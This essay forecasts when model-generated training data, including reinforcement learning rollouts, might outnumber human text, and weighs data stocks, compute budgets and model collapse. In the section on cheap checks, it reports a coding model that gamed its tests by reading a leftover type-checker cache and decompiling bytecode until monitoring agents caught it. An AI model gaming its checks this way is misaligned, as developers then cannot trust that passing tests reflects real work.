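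Copyright can shrink the stock further. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, or about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. The stock is much larger if it includes all of Common Crawl, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts at more than 300 billion pages, probably over 100 trillion tokens, with 3 to 5 billion pages added each month.

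The table gives the year in which a training set would match each estimate if it started at 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year.

| What the estimate counts | Tokens | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text (*The Common Pile v0.1*) | 2 trillion | Before April 2024 |
| High-quality public text (Bengio and colleagues) | 10 trillion | Before April 2024 |
| Common Crawl, unfiltered (Villalobos and colleagues) | 130 trillion | 2026 |
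| Effective stock in 2024 (Villalobos and colleagues) | 300 trillion | 2027 |
| Indexed web, unfiltered (Villalobos and colleagues) | 510 trillion | 2028 |
| Whole web, with closed platforms (Villalobos and colleagues) | 3,100 trillion | 2030 |

These totals cover all languages, and scarcity is much worse in some of them. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share holds for tokens, the indexed web has under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. A Chinese developer can still teach a model mathematics from English pages, but it may need to generate Chinese text years before it runs out of text in general.

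### Blocked crawlers and a changing web

Website owners also reduce the usable stock by restricting crawlers. According to *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed* (2024), Common Crawl had less access to web content in 2024 than before ChatGPT because media companies and social platforms had started to rethink their licensing.

Even if the 45% that the Data Provenance Initiative found restricted in some cases were removed from the entire effective stock, exhaustion would come log₁₀(1/0.55)/0.38 years earlier, or about eight months. This overstates the loss of old text, because new restrictions do not delete the copies that developers and Common Crawl already hold.

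Copyright disputes could reduce the quality of training text more than its quantity. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* argues that copyright is unlikely to reduce the overall volume of text by much. An individual blogger can seldom prove that a developer used a post, let alone afford a lawsuit. Large publishers can sue, but they can also sell licences, as The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media have done with OpenAI. If negotiations fail, the lost text will disproportionately be books and reputable news, which developers would least like to lose. The exhaustion date doesn't reflect this difference in quality, because its calculation counts all tokens that pass the filter equally, whether they come from a newspaper investigation or a hotel description.

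Developers have looked elsewhere for good text. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on the used-book trade, reports that AI companies place orders for 1,000 to a million books. At 80,000 words each, a million books would yield about 0.1 trillion tokens, or one four-thousandth of 400 trillion. Companies placing the largest orders therefore presumably care more about what is in the books than about running out of tokens.

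New writing is a separate problem. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, but that fell below 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT's release, 爱范儿 reports. The most skilled and respected contributors were more likely to leave than others. People now ask chatbots their questions instead, and the exchanges stay on the chatbot companies' servers. More than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship, according to a Pew finding cited in The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026).

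Neither trend changes the date much. If people stopped adding to the web, the effective stock would stay at 300 trillion tokens instead of approaching 400 trillion, and exhaustion would come about four months sooner. But a model trained on this web would know less about recent software. The Pew figure also undermines the idea of using up "all human text", since much of what crawlers now collect may not have been written by people.

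### Revisions since 2024

Epoch AI has revisited the forecast without changing it much. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, also from 2024, estimated that the indexed web was about 30 times larger than the largest known training set. Training a model with 30 times the parameters on 30 times the data takes 900 times the computation. With computation growing fourfold a year, Epoch AI expected developers to reach this "data wall" in about five years, or around 2029.

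Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, sounds more urgent. It estimates that training sets grow 2.7-fold a year and calls it plausible that developers could exhaust public text before 2027, although another passage says before 2030. The earlier date requires a stock near the low end of the report's range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, because at that growth rate a training set of 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would reach only about 220 trillion by the start of 2027. Although 2026 is almost over, few developers publish the dataset sizes needed to check the earlier forecast.

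Newer figures on computing power still give a date of 2028. The largest training run in Epoch AI's key findings is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the formula above converts to 41 trillion tokens. The true number was probably lower because part of the computation went into reinforcement learning. Exhausting the stock would take a run with 100 times as much computation. Training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that pace, the hundredfold increase would take 2.9 years, so a run of that size would arrive in mid-2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its work, includes studies of chips, data centres and computing capacity from April to November 2026, but no new forecast for text.

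Pretraining computation has not grown smoothly, though. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause in growth: data centres take time to build, and developers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into better performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the trend. A developer that skips a year of growth in pretraining delays the date when it runs out of human text by a year, and it might skip several if reinforcement learning keeps improving performance more for the same computation.

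### From exhaustion to the crossover

Suppose a developer uses the whole effective stock in early 2028, finds no more human text, and keeps enlarging its training set 2.4-fold a year using only generated text. The generated share is then 1 − H/D, where H is the human stock and D is the size of the training set. The share reaches one half when D is twice H, which takes log₁₀(2)/0.38, or about 0.8 years, so the crossover in pretraining would come near the end of 2028. The share would reach 90% after 2.6 years, in the second half of 2030.

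Generated data would match human data even sooner in a count of distinct tokens. The effective stock of 400 trillion human tokens consists of about 130 trillion distinct tokens that the model reads several times. If the model reads each generated token once, the developer needs only 130 trillion generated tokens to match the human total, and would have them about four months after the human stock is exhausted.

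By the first count, the developer has to generate 400 trillion tokens in under ten months. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day across all users, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, 400 trillion would have taken nearly nine years. Capacity has grown a lot since then, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a single year. The volume looks achievable, but a developer would have to want that much generated text and be willing to pay for the computation.

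Developers started generating training data before human text ran out, which contradicts another of the calculation's assumptions. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason using human-written problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI estimates that these problems totaled tens of millions of tokens, and the model produced trillions of tokens while attempting them, on the order of 100,000 for each human-written one. This was years before the forecast exhaustion date, and DeepSeek still had plenty of web pages left, but they mostly lacked the worked reasoning it wanted.

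A more realistic calculation assumes that generated text supplies part of the growth from any starting point. If a training set starts with H human tokens and grows to D tokens, and a fraction f of the added tokens is generated, then the generated share of the whole set is f(1 − H/D). That share reaches one half when the set has grown by a factor of 2f/(2f − 1).

| Generated part of all growth | Growth needed for the crossover | Time at 2.4-fold a year |
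|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2-fold | 0.8 years |
| 75% | 3-fold | 1.3 years |
| 60% | 6-fold | 2.0 years |
| 50% or less | Never enough | Never |

If a developer had 15 trillion human tokens in April 2024 and has since generated 60% of everything it added, it would have passed the crossover in spring 2026, with 45 trillion human tokens in a set of 90 trillion. Those human tokens are about a ninth of the effective stock in 2028. The developer would also exhaust the stock about a year later than it otherwise would, because it would be using human text more slowly. Generating data early therefore makes the crossover earlier and exhaustion later, so either date is a poor guide to the other.

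Even after human text runs out, the crossover never comes if generated text fills half the gap or less and other kinds of data fill the rest, as in the bottom row of the table. Developers have several other kinds to choose from, although hiring people to write more is far too expensive at this scale.

Private writing is the largest reserve of human text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that using them would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. Fortune (2024) reported that a shortage would pressure companies to use emails and text messages. But the people who wrote those messages never expected a developer to train on them, and most of the writing is worse than an ordinary web page. It also belongs to rival companies, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. For example, OpenAI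 would not have the Facebook posts that Meta could train on.

The size of the reserve of images and video depends on how many tokens each image or second of video counts for. Epoch AI estimates that the internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second, they add roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as much as the text. Some models have used 1,024 tokens per image, which would bring the images alone to 10,000 trillion. People took most of these pictures, so a developer that used them to make up for a shortage of text would keep the generated share of its data low. However, it is unclear how much language a model can learn from them, and much of the video shows little activity.

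A developer could also train a larger model on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They calculate that this can match the effect of up to two more orders of magnitude of computation before the gains level off. At fivefold growth a year, two orders of magnitude last 2.9 years. A developer that exhausted human text in 2028 could therefore keep improving its models until about 2031 without generating any text. The resulting models would be expensive to run, which is a strong reason not to rely on this for long. Getting more benefit from repeated text would add less time, since raising the maximum gain from five to the full 15 delays exhaustion by about 15 months.

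Better training methods could remove the gap. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8. If all of this came from learning more per token, it would offset the growth in training sets, which is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, and developers could keep improving their models with the text they already had. Some of the gain surely comes from faster arithmetic and better model designs that leave the need for data unchanged, and nobody knows how much comes from learning more per token.

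In a comment on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, an Epoch AI researcher described a "soft consensus" in the group that data would be a smaller obstacle than computing power, because generated text and data efficiency would make up for the shortage. The researcher added that this was "more based on intuition than rigorous research". Which of the two contributes more may not matter for AI progress, but it matters a great deal for the crossover, because generated text raises the generated share, while better data efficiency lets developers go on using mostly human text.

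## The view that checked trial and error will outgrow human text

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will come to learn mainly from their own experience. For today's language models, that mostly means model-generated rollouts. Their forecast does not rely on rewritten web pages, and they expect data from experience to surpass human data in quality as well as scale.

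### Why Silver and Sutton expect the change

Silver and Sutton argue partly from scarcity, but they define it more narrowly than Villalobos and colleagues do. They count only data that can still improve a strong system, and they think developers have used up most of it or soon will. A model that already solves undergraduate physics problems gains little from another million pages of homework help, even if the web still has them. They also think imitation limits what a model can learn. Human writing contains no proof of a theorem that nobody has proved, so a model that only copies people cannot learn one from it.

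Another of their reasons is that they want data that improves as the learner improves, which sets them apart from most people who forecast that model-generated data will dominate. They warn that "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". For example, a prompt that turns web pages into FAQs will yield much the same material next year, whereas a model's attempts at hard tasks change as the model does.

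Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have since called synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They hold that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting what it has learned. Sutton told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that the transfer of knowledge from people to machines had reached its limit, according to 第一财经's *强化学习之父* (2026).

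Neither man gives a year for the transition, but the 2025 paper calls it "imminent" and says it may already have started. Both men have since co-founded companies that depend on the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's start-up, valued at $5 billion, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

Those systems are the best precedent for the forecast. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go entirely from games against itself, so its generated share was 100%. It discovered strategies that changed how people play. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in 2024, learned olympiad geometry from about 100 million artificial examples and no human proofs. But a rule-based program produced those examples in advance, so AlphaGeometry is a success for static data generation, which Silver and Sutton expect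 to fall behind.

Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems never moved on from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Language models did so by learning from human text. They forecast that developers can now combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

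DeepSeek's published method, called GRPO, shows the mechanism. The developer takes a task with a checkable answer and has the model attempt it several times. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A verifier gives each attempt a score r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the training program compares that score with the rest of the group:

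advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Useful tasks are therefore those the model solves only some of the time, and these change as it improves. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), an account of the computing behind the open model family Olmo 3, describes discarding prompts that the model already passed too often. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding-tool company Cursor,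 the model began to get most of its training problems right during a run, so the company selected and created harder ones as training went on.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning without worked examples. DeepSeek started from a pretrained base model and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The model began to reconsider its steps and try alternative approaches without being shown how. Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, since neither reward depended on clear prose. For R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples.

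### From a few thousand tasks to trillions of tokens

The volume of rollouts is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task and the tokens per attempt. The first row below is a reconstruction of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, and the other rows are invented.

| Run | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
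| Phi-4-reasoning | 5,760 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.46 billion |
| Mathematics | 200,000 | 64 | 10,000 | 128 billion |
| Coding agent | 200,000 | 64 | 200,000 | 2.6 trillion |
| Larger coding agent | 1 million | 64 | 200,000 | 12.8 trillion |

The third row differs from the second only in having longer attempts, which multiply the total by 20. Such lengths are realistic, since Olmo 3's rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens and Cursor writes that its own can span hundreds of thousands. The total in the last row is close to the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training set, yet the tasks needed to generate it might fit on a single hard drive.

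Some tokens in an agent's rollout don't come from a model. A coding agent reads files that people wrote, along with error messages and test results. If half of the 200,000 tokens are things the agent read, the third run supplies 1.3 trillion model-generated tokens instead of 2.6 trillion. Silver and Sutton also imagine agents that monitor a user's sleep for months or operate a telescope, and most of that data would be measurements, written by neither people nor models. Data from experience could therefore far exceed human text while the model-generated share stayed below half.

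Developers also need enough tasks. Epoch AI warns that suitable problems are limited, and that enough varied ones may be hard to find, write or generate. Models now do some of this work. Cursor has an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then trains a model to rebuild it, using the existing tests to check the result. Cursor's Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In *EnvFactory* (2026), a model built practice environments for agents, using about three minutes of chip time per environment and succeeding 93% of the time. Quantity therefore looks easier to achieve than variety, and many tasks of one kind, such as rebuilding deleted features, may still teach a model less than a more varied set.

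### Where checks are cheap and where they are not

A developer can generate rollouts on any subject, but a model can learn from them only where something can score them. Scoring is easy in games, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics and code, where verifiers take little compute to run. Bengio and colleagues report that capabilities have improved most in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, and that the gains increasingly come from post-training. One would expect this pattern if ease of checking determines where reinforcement learning works, though those fields also attract the most effort.

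Even in code, the checks have gaps, because passing the tests shows that a program behaves correctly in the cases tested but not how the model got there. Cursor describes two rollouts in which Composer 2.5 found a way around the intended work. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type-checker and worked out the file's format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents. Without them, training would have rewarded these workarounds, which became more sophisticated as the model improved.

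Most other writing has no comparable verifier. People can rate the model's outputs, but Silver and Sutton object that the rater's judgement then limits the model, because it gets no reward for a good strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They would rather score consequences, such as whether someone who ate a cake found it tasty, than an expert's advance judgement of the recipe. Similarly, a tutoring system could learn from its students' exam marks, and a health assistant from a user's resting heart rate.

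These rewards exist, but they are slow. A computer can check thousands of sums in a second, whereas a student may sit one exam a term, and the mark depends on much besides the tutor. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience, such as drug trials, takes time. They present this as a possible safety benefit because it would slow AI self-improvement. It must also slow the shift they forecast, at least outside software.

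Developers can also use a learned judge, a model that scores another model's work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each field, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, with reward models tailored to each field's criteria for success. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the experts. This applies reinforcement learning to a task as loosely defined as following instructions, but it does not show that the judges for that task are as reliable as a test suite.

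Another approach is to break a vague judgement into a rubric, a list of smaller questions with clearer answers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) did something similar for travel planning. A model converted each free-text itinerary into structured data, and automated checks then measured whether the plan met common-sense and hard constraints. This makes a good part of the task checkable, but it misses anything not on the list, such as whether the traveller would enjoy the trip.

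Judges' mistakes do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, 95% of the rewarded answers will be good, but if only 1% are good, that share falls to 16% and training mostly reinforces mistakes. Real judges are probably worse, because their errors follow patterns. A judge that gives confident prose higher scores will teach the model to write confidently. Judging also uses computing power that a unit test does not, enough that Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counts it as a separate part of the budget, alongside generating rollouts and updating the model.

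The evidence that learned judges can extend trial-and-error training to the rest of human work is still weak. In 2025, Epoch AI considered it "highly uncertain" whether reasoning training would carry over to fuzzier fields. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) noted that much of the effort since OpenAI's first reasoning models had gone into fields beyond mathematics and coding, but that doesn't show how well the training works there. Even without success in those fields, tokens from rollouts could outnumber human tokens, because mathematics and code alone can supply trillions of them, provided that more practice there keeps improving models.

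### How much computing power reinforcement learning takes

At the end of 2024, reinforcement learning made up a very small share of training budgets. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours for all post-training, out of a total of 2.788 million. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning but rushing to increase that to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, which was released four months earlier, and Epoch AI interprets that figure as covering only reasoning training.

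Among named models, Grok 4 has the highest figure for reinforcement learning computation relative to pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, points to a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch video, which suggests that the company used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that level. At the low end, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 chip-hours of reinforcement learning and about 35,000 of continued pretraining.

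| Model | Reinforcement learning's share of training | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | Chip-hours, all post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 17% | Operations, estimated |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Under 1% | Operations, estimated |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under 0.01% | Operations, estimated |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 50% | Company chart without figures |
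| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | About 8% | Chip-hours, including preference training |
| Indic-first model (2026) | 1.4% | Chip-hours, excluding the original base model |

The very low shares are partly misleading. Nvidia first trained Llama-Nemotron on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on output from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models therefore started from the results of another company's reinforcement learning and needed little of their own.

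The share also depends on whether one counts experiments. Reinforcement learning used 17% of all the chip-hours for Olmo 3, including failed runs and trials. That is twice its share of the final run for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

The evidence about the strongest models of 2026 is only indirect. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning. In February, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies data to Google DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. A supplier's work is a poor measure of any laboratory's token count, but it also suggests that reinforcement learning is growing.

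Reinforcement learning's share of training tokens is smaller than its share of computation, which weakens the forecast. A rollout token takes about eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it, while a pretraining token takes only the six. A developer that splits computation equally between the two stages therefore gets three rollout tokens for every four pretraining tokens. If people wrote all the pretraining text, 43% of the tokens would be model-generated. Reinforcement learning would need 57% of the computation to bring that share to half. DeepSeek-R1 fits this rule fairly well. Its reinforcement learning used about 20% as much computation as its base model's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule predicts 2.2 trillion rollout tokens. Epoch AI estimates about 2 trillion, which is 12% of the tokens across the two stages.

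In practice, reinforcement learning's share of training tokens can be much smaller than its share of computing time. Chips spend much of their time waiting during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI assumes that they run at 5–20% of their peak speed, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that the chips doing the updates sat idle about 75% of the time because generation was slow. The updates for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model covered 18.7 billion tokens. Its pretraining took 1.05 million chip-hours, which at Epoch AI's assumed speeds implies between 3 and 7 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning thus took up to 8% of the chip-hours and supplied less than 1% of the tokens. A large company probably wastes less, but taking a figure like Grok 4's to mean that half the training data was generated still overestimates the generated share.

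The best share of training for reinforcement learning also may not keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of dividing fixed budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. For larger models, extra reinforcement learning barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and sometimes lowered it. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found in a simplified network that pretraining should get the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Both papers used models far smaller than any commercial one, so neither result settles what a frontier developer should do, but they make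 it risky to extrapolate linearly from the jump between o1 and o3.

### The debt to human text

Nearly every language model that learns by trial and error has first read trillions of tokens of mostly human text. Practice can help only after pretraining has made the model able to succeed occasionally, as in Byrnes's example. Better pretraining also makes practice more productive. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss, meaning better prediction of text, led to better results from reinforcement learning. Practice on checkable tasks is also a poor way to learn facts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that matched GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, which its developers attribute to less total training.

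Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. AlphaProof, for example, began with human proofs. Altman's thought experiment goes further, because it imagines learning mathematics with no human data. On Silver and Sutton's view, human text is a one-time requirement. If a model reads 15 trillion human tokens and then practises for 2 trillion, the generated share is 12%. If the practice grows to 60 trillion tokens, the share is 80%, although the model could not read the tasks without the first 15 trillion. Human data is therefore still necessary, but that does not prevent the crossover.

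### The objection that rollouts teach too little

Ord's objection is more serious, because it concerns whether developers will pay for this much trial and error. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, which is a ten-thousandth of a bit per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens. When the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the result carries 0.08 bits for the whole rollout. Longer tasks provide even less information per token, and they are the ones that produce trillions of tokens.

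Ord looks for the effect in OpenAI's published charts for o1. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. A 100-fold increase in the computation the trained model used to think raised it from about 20% to 80%. Extending these trends, Ord estimates that it takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning to match the improvement from a 100-fold increase in thinking, and that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

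This was affordable while reinforcement learning was 1% of the cost of training. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. If Ord is right, growth in rollouts should slow sharply at about the time they begin to rival human text.

Epoch AI replies that the 10,000-fold figure is based on a few points from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. It also expects better methods to have improved the returns since o1, and cites an experiment in which one method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computation, though at a much smaller scale. *DeepSearch* (2025) partly supports both sides. In its tests on a small mathematics model, training for longer brought diminishing gains, but a more systematic search through possible solutions did better with less computation.

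Developers can also get more than one bit of information from a rollout. When Composer 2.5 calls a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point in the record listing the available tools, then trains the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. This corrects the model at the exact step where it went wrong, much as in pretraining. Silver and Sutton propose that agents also learn to predict the effects of their actions, so that they learn from every observation, whether or not a reward follows. That would almost completely answer the objection about information, but they present it as a research direction, without results from language models.

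Ord accepts that reinforcement learning can take systems past the human level, which imitation has trouble doing, so a bit of information from a verifier may be worth far more than a bit from a web page. Low information per token also does not by itself keep the generated share of training data low. If a model needs a thousand rollouts to learn one trick, and the developer thinks the trick is worth the money, the developer will add a thousand rollouts to the training data. Better feedback could delay the crossover, because the model might learn the same trick from only ten rollouts.

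## The view that human data will keep the larger part because generated text has limits

Sceptics can accept that rollouts will multiply and still expect people to have written most of the text in pretraining. In their view, developers will add generated text until more of it stops helping, then fill the rest of the training set with human writing. Altman's doubt in 2024 about training a model on a quadrillion generated tokens is consistent with this view.

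The best-known argument for this view is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare content and variety. A less famous argument, which matters more for the crossover, is that the best mixture may contain less than half generated text even in a single round of training, before collapse can occur.

### How models lose what they copy

Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain village festival. A model that learns this data perfectly will also mention the festival in one document per million on average. If a developer has the model generate a million new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the festival. In that case, a next model trained only on the new documents cannot learn about it. After five such generations, there is a 73% chance that the festival has disappeared from the data, while common topics such as football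 and the weather remain.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if each new model is trained on the previous one's output, the process eventually ends with a model that produces the same thing every time. This happens even if each model learns its data perfectly. Real models also add errors, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best fit.

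The team also ran an experiment on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it read each block of 64 tokens and write the next 64, and trained the next generation on its output. They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. Fine-tuning on the human text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text with no human data did worse, losing "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation trained on generated text wrote about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

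In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the damage was minor. The paper is famous for the first version, but the second is closer to what a developer would do. The setup was also harsh because the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which removes variety, and nobody filtered the results.

### Adding generated text without throwing the old text away

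Developers do not normally delete their human data when they generate new text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third. They therefore tested both replacing old data with generated text and adding generated text to it. They used models of 9 to 125 million parameters pretrained on TinyStories, each of which wrote a new dataset the same size as the one it was trained on.

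Replacing the data made every model worse with each generation. When the data accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. Some of that benefit could have come from having a larger dataset, so the team also tried fully generated datasets that grew at the same rate. Models trained on these still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple statistical model explains the difference. Suppose each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data and then produces new data from its fit. If the new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the error after n generations is n times that of the first. If the data accumulates, generation i contributes only one part in i of the dataset, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is

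1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

so the error never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first generation. For fully generated datasets that keep growing, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. That sum has no upper limit but grows slowly, reaching 2.9 after ten generations and 5.2 after a hundred.

By the fifth generation of the accumulating experiment, four fifths of the training data was generated, so a model can avoid collapse even when more than half of its data is generated. However, the original dataset, TinyStories, is itself model-generated, so the experiment supports keeping the original data whether a person or a model wrote it. Accumulation worked less well with images. An image model's error still rose slowly, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

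### How little human text is enough

Theoretical work in 2026 mostly agrees that some human data prevents the worst outcomes, without agreeing on how much. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses data with a bell-curve distribution and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the picture qualitatively. For pure replacement, it proves that after T generations the expected distance from the original distribution is at least

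1 − exp(−T²d / 128πn)

where 0 means identical, 1 means no overlap, d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample size. With a thousand samples per dimension, the formula guarantees a distance of only 2.5% after a hundred generations, but 63% after about 630. The actual damage could be much greater, since this is a minimum.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that repeated training stays within a stable range once the ratio of human to generated data passes a threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also recommends keeping a sufficiently high ratio of real data. Caswell (2026) reported in June, in *The internet is full of AI slop*, that tiny amounts of human data may be enough. Changing the training method might also help. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a study that gave less weight to tokens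 the model already predicted with great confidence. Models trained this way reportedly tolerated 2.3 times as much generated data before showing signs of collapse.

Other results seem to contradict this. Kang and colleagues discuss earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that a training set with as little as 1% generated text could cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. This finding and the finding that 1% human text is enough to save a model can both be true, because researchers define "collapse" differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions from the literature. The strictest counts any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, while a looser one requires the error to become catastrophic. A little human text can prevent catastrophic error even if the generated text still does some harm.

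The strict definition is too strict for forecasting. A developer short of human text wants to know whether adding generated text works better than its other options, and may not care whether the same amount of fresh human text would have been slightly better.

The sceptics' argument that generated text goes out of date still holds. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) separates this problem from the loss of detail in copying, and raises the question of who will keep producing new knowledge if models leave people no reason to. The decline of Stack Overflow makes this a practical question for programming. But AI developers could need new human text every year without needing much of it, so the argument is better support for the claim that human data is indispensable than for the claim that it will be the majority.

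Average scores can also hide losses in rare material. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities whose languages and cultures have little text online, argues that model collapse would harm them disproportionately, though it acknowledges that the severity of collapse is uncertain. A developer might reasonably use much more generated text in English than in a language with little text online, such as Old Aramaic.

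### The best mixture when human text is plentiful

Kang and colleagues made the most thorough search for the best share of generated text in training data. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from an unfiltered web crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral rewrote some of those pages in the style of an encyclopedia and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbooks, taking only the topics from the web.

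Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained on the raw crawl, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds raw text reached the same error 5 to 10 times as fast in the larger runs. Models trained only on textbooks had a notably higher error than those trained on the crawl. Using textbooks for a third of the data helped once training passed about 20 billion tokens, but using them for two thirds was worse than using none.

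The team then trained about 400 more models to find the best share of generated text more precisely. For encyclopedia-style text, it was about 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from around 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Taken at face value, these results are strong evidence for a ceiling below one half.

The figure of 30% is less exact than it looks, because the finer search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. Exceeding it also made little difference, since mixtures with 33% and 67% rephrased text performed similarly in the main experiments. A developer with other reasons to generate text, such as a lack of human text on some subject, would lose little by going past one half.

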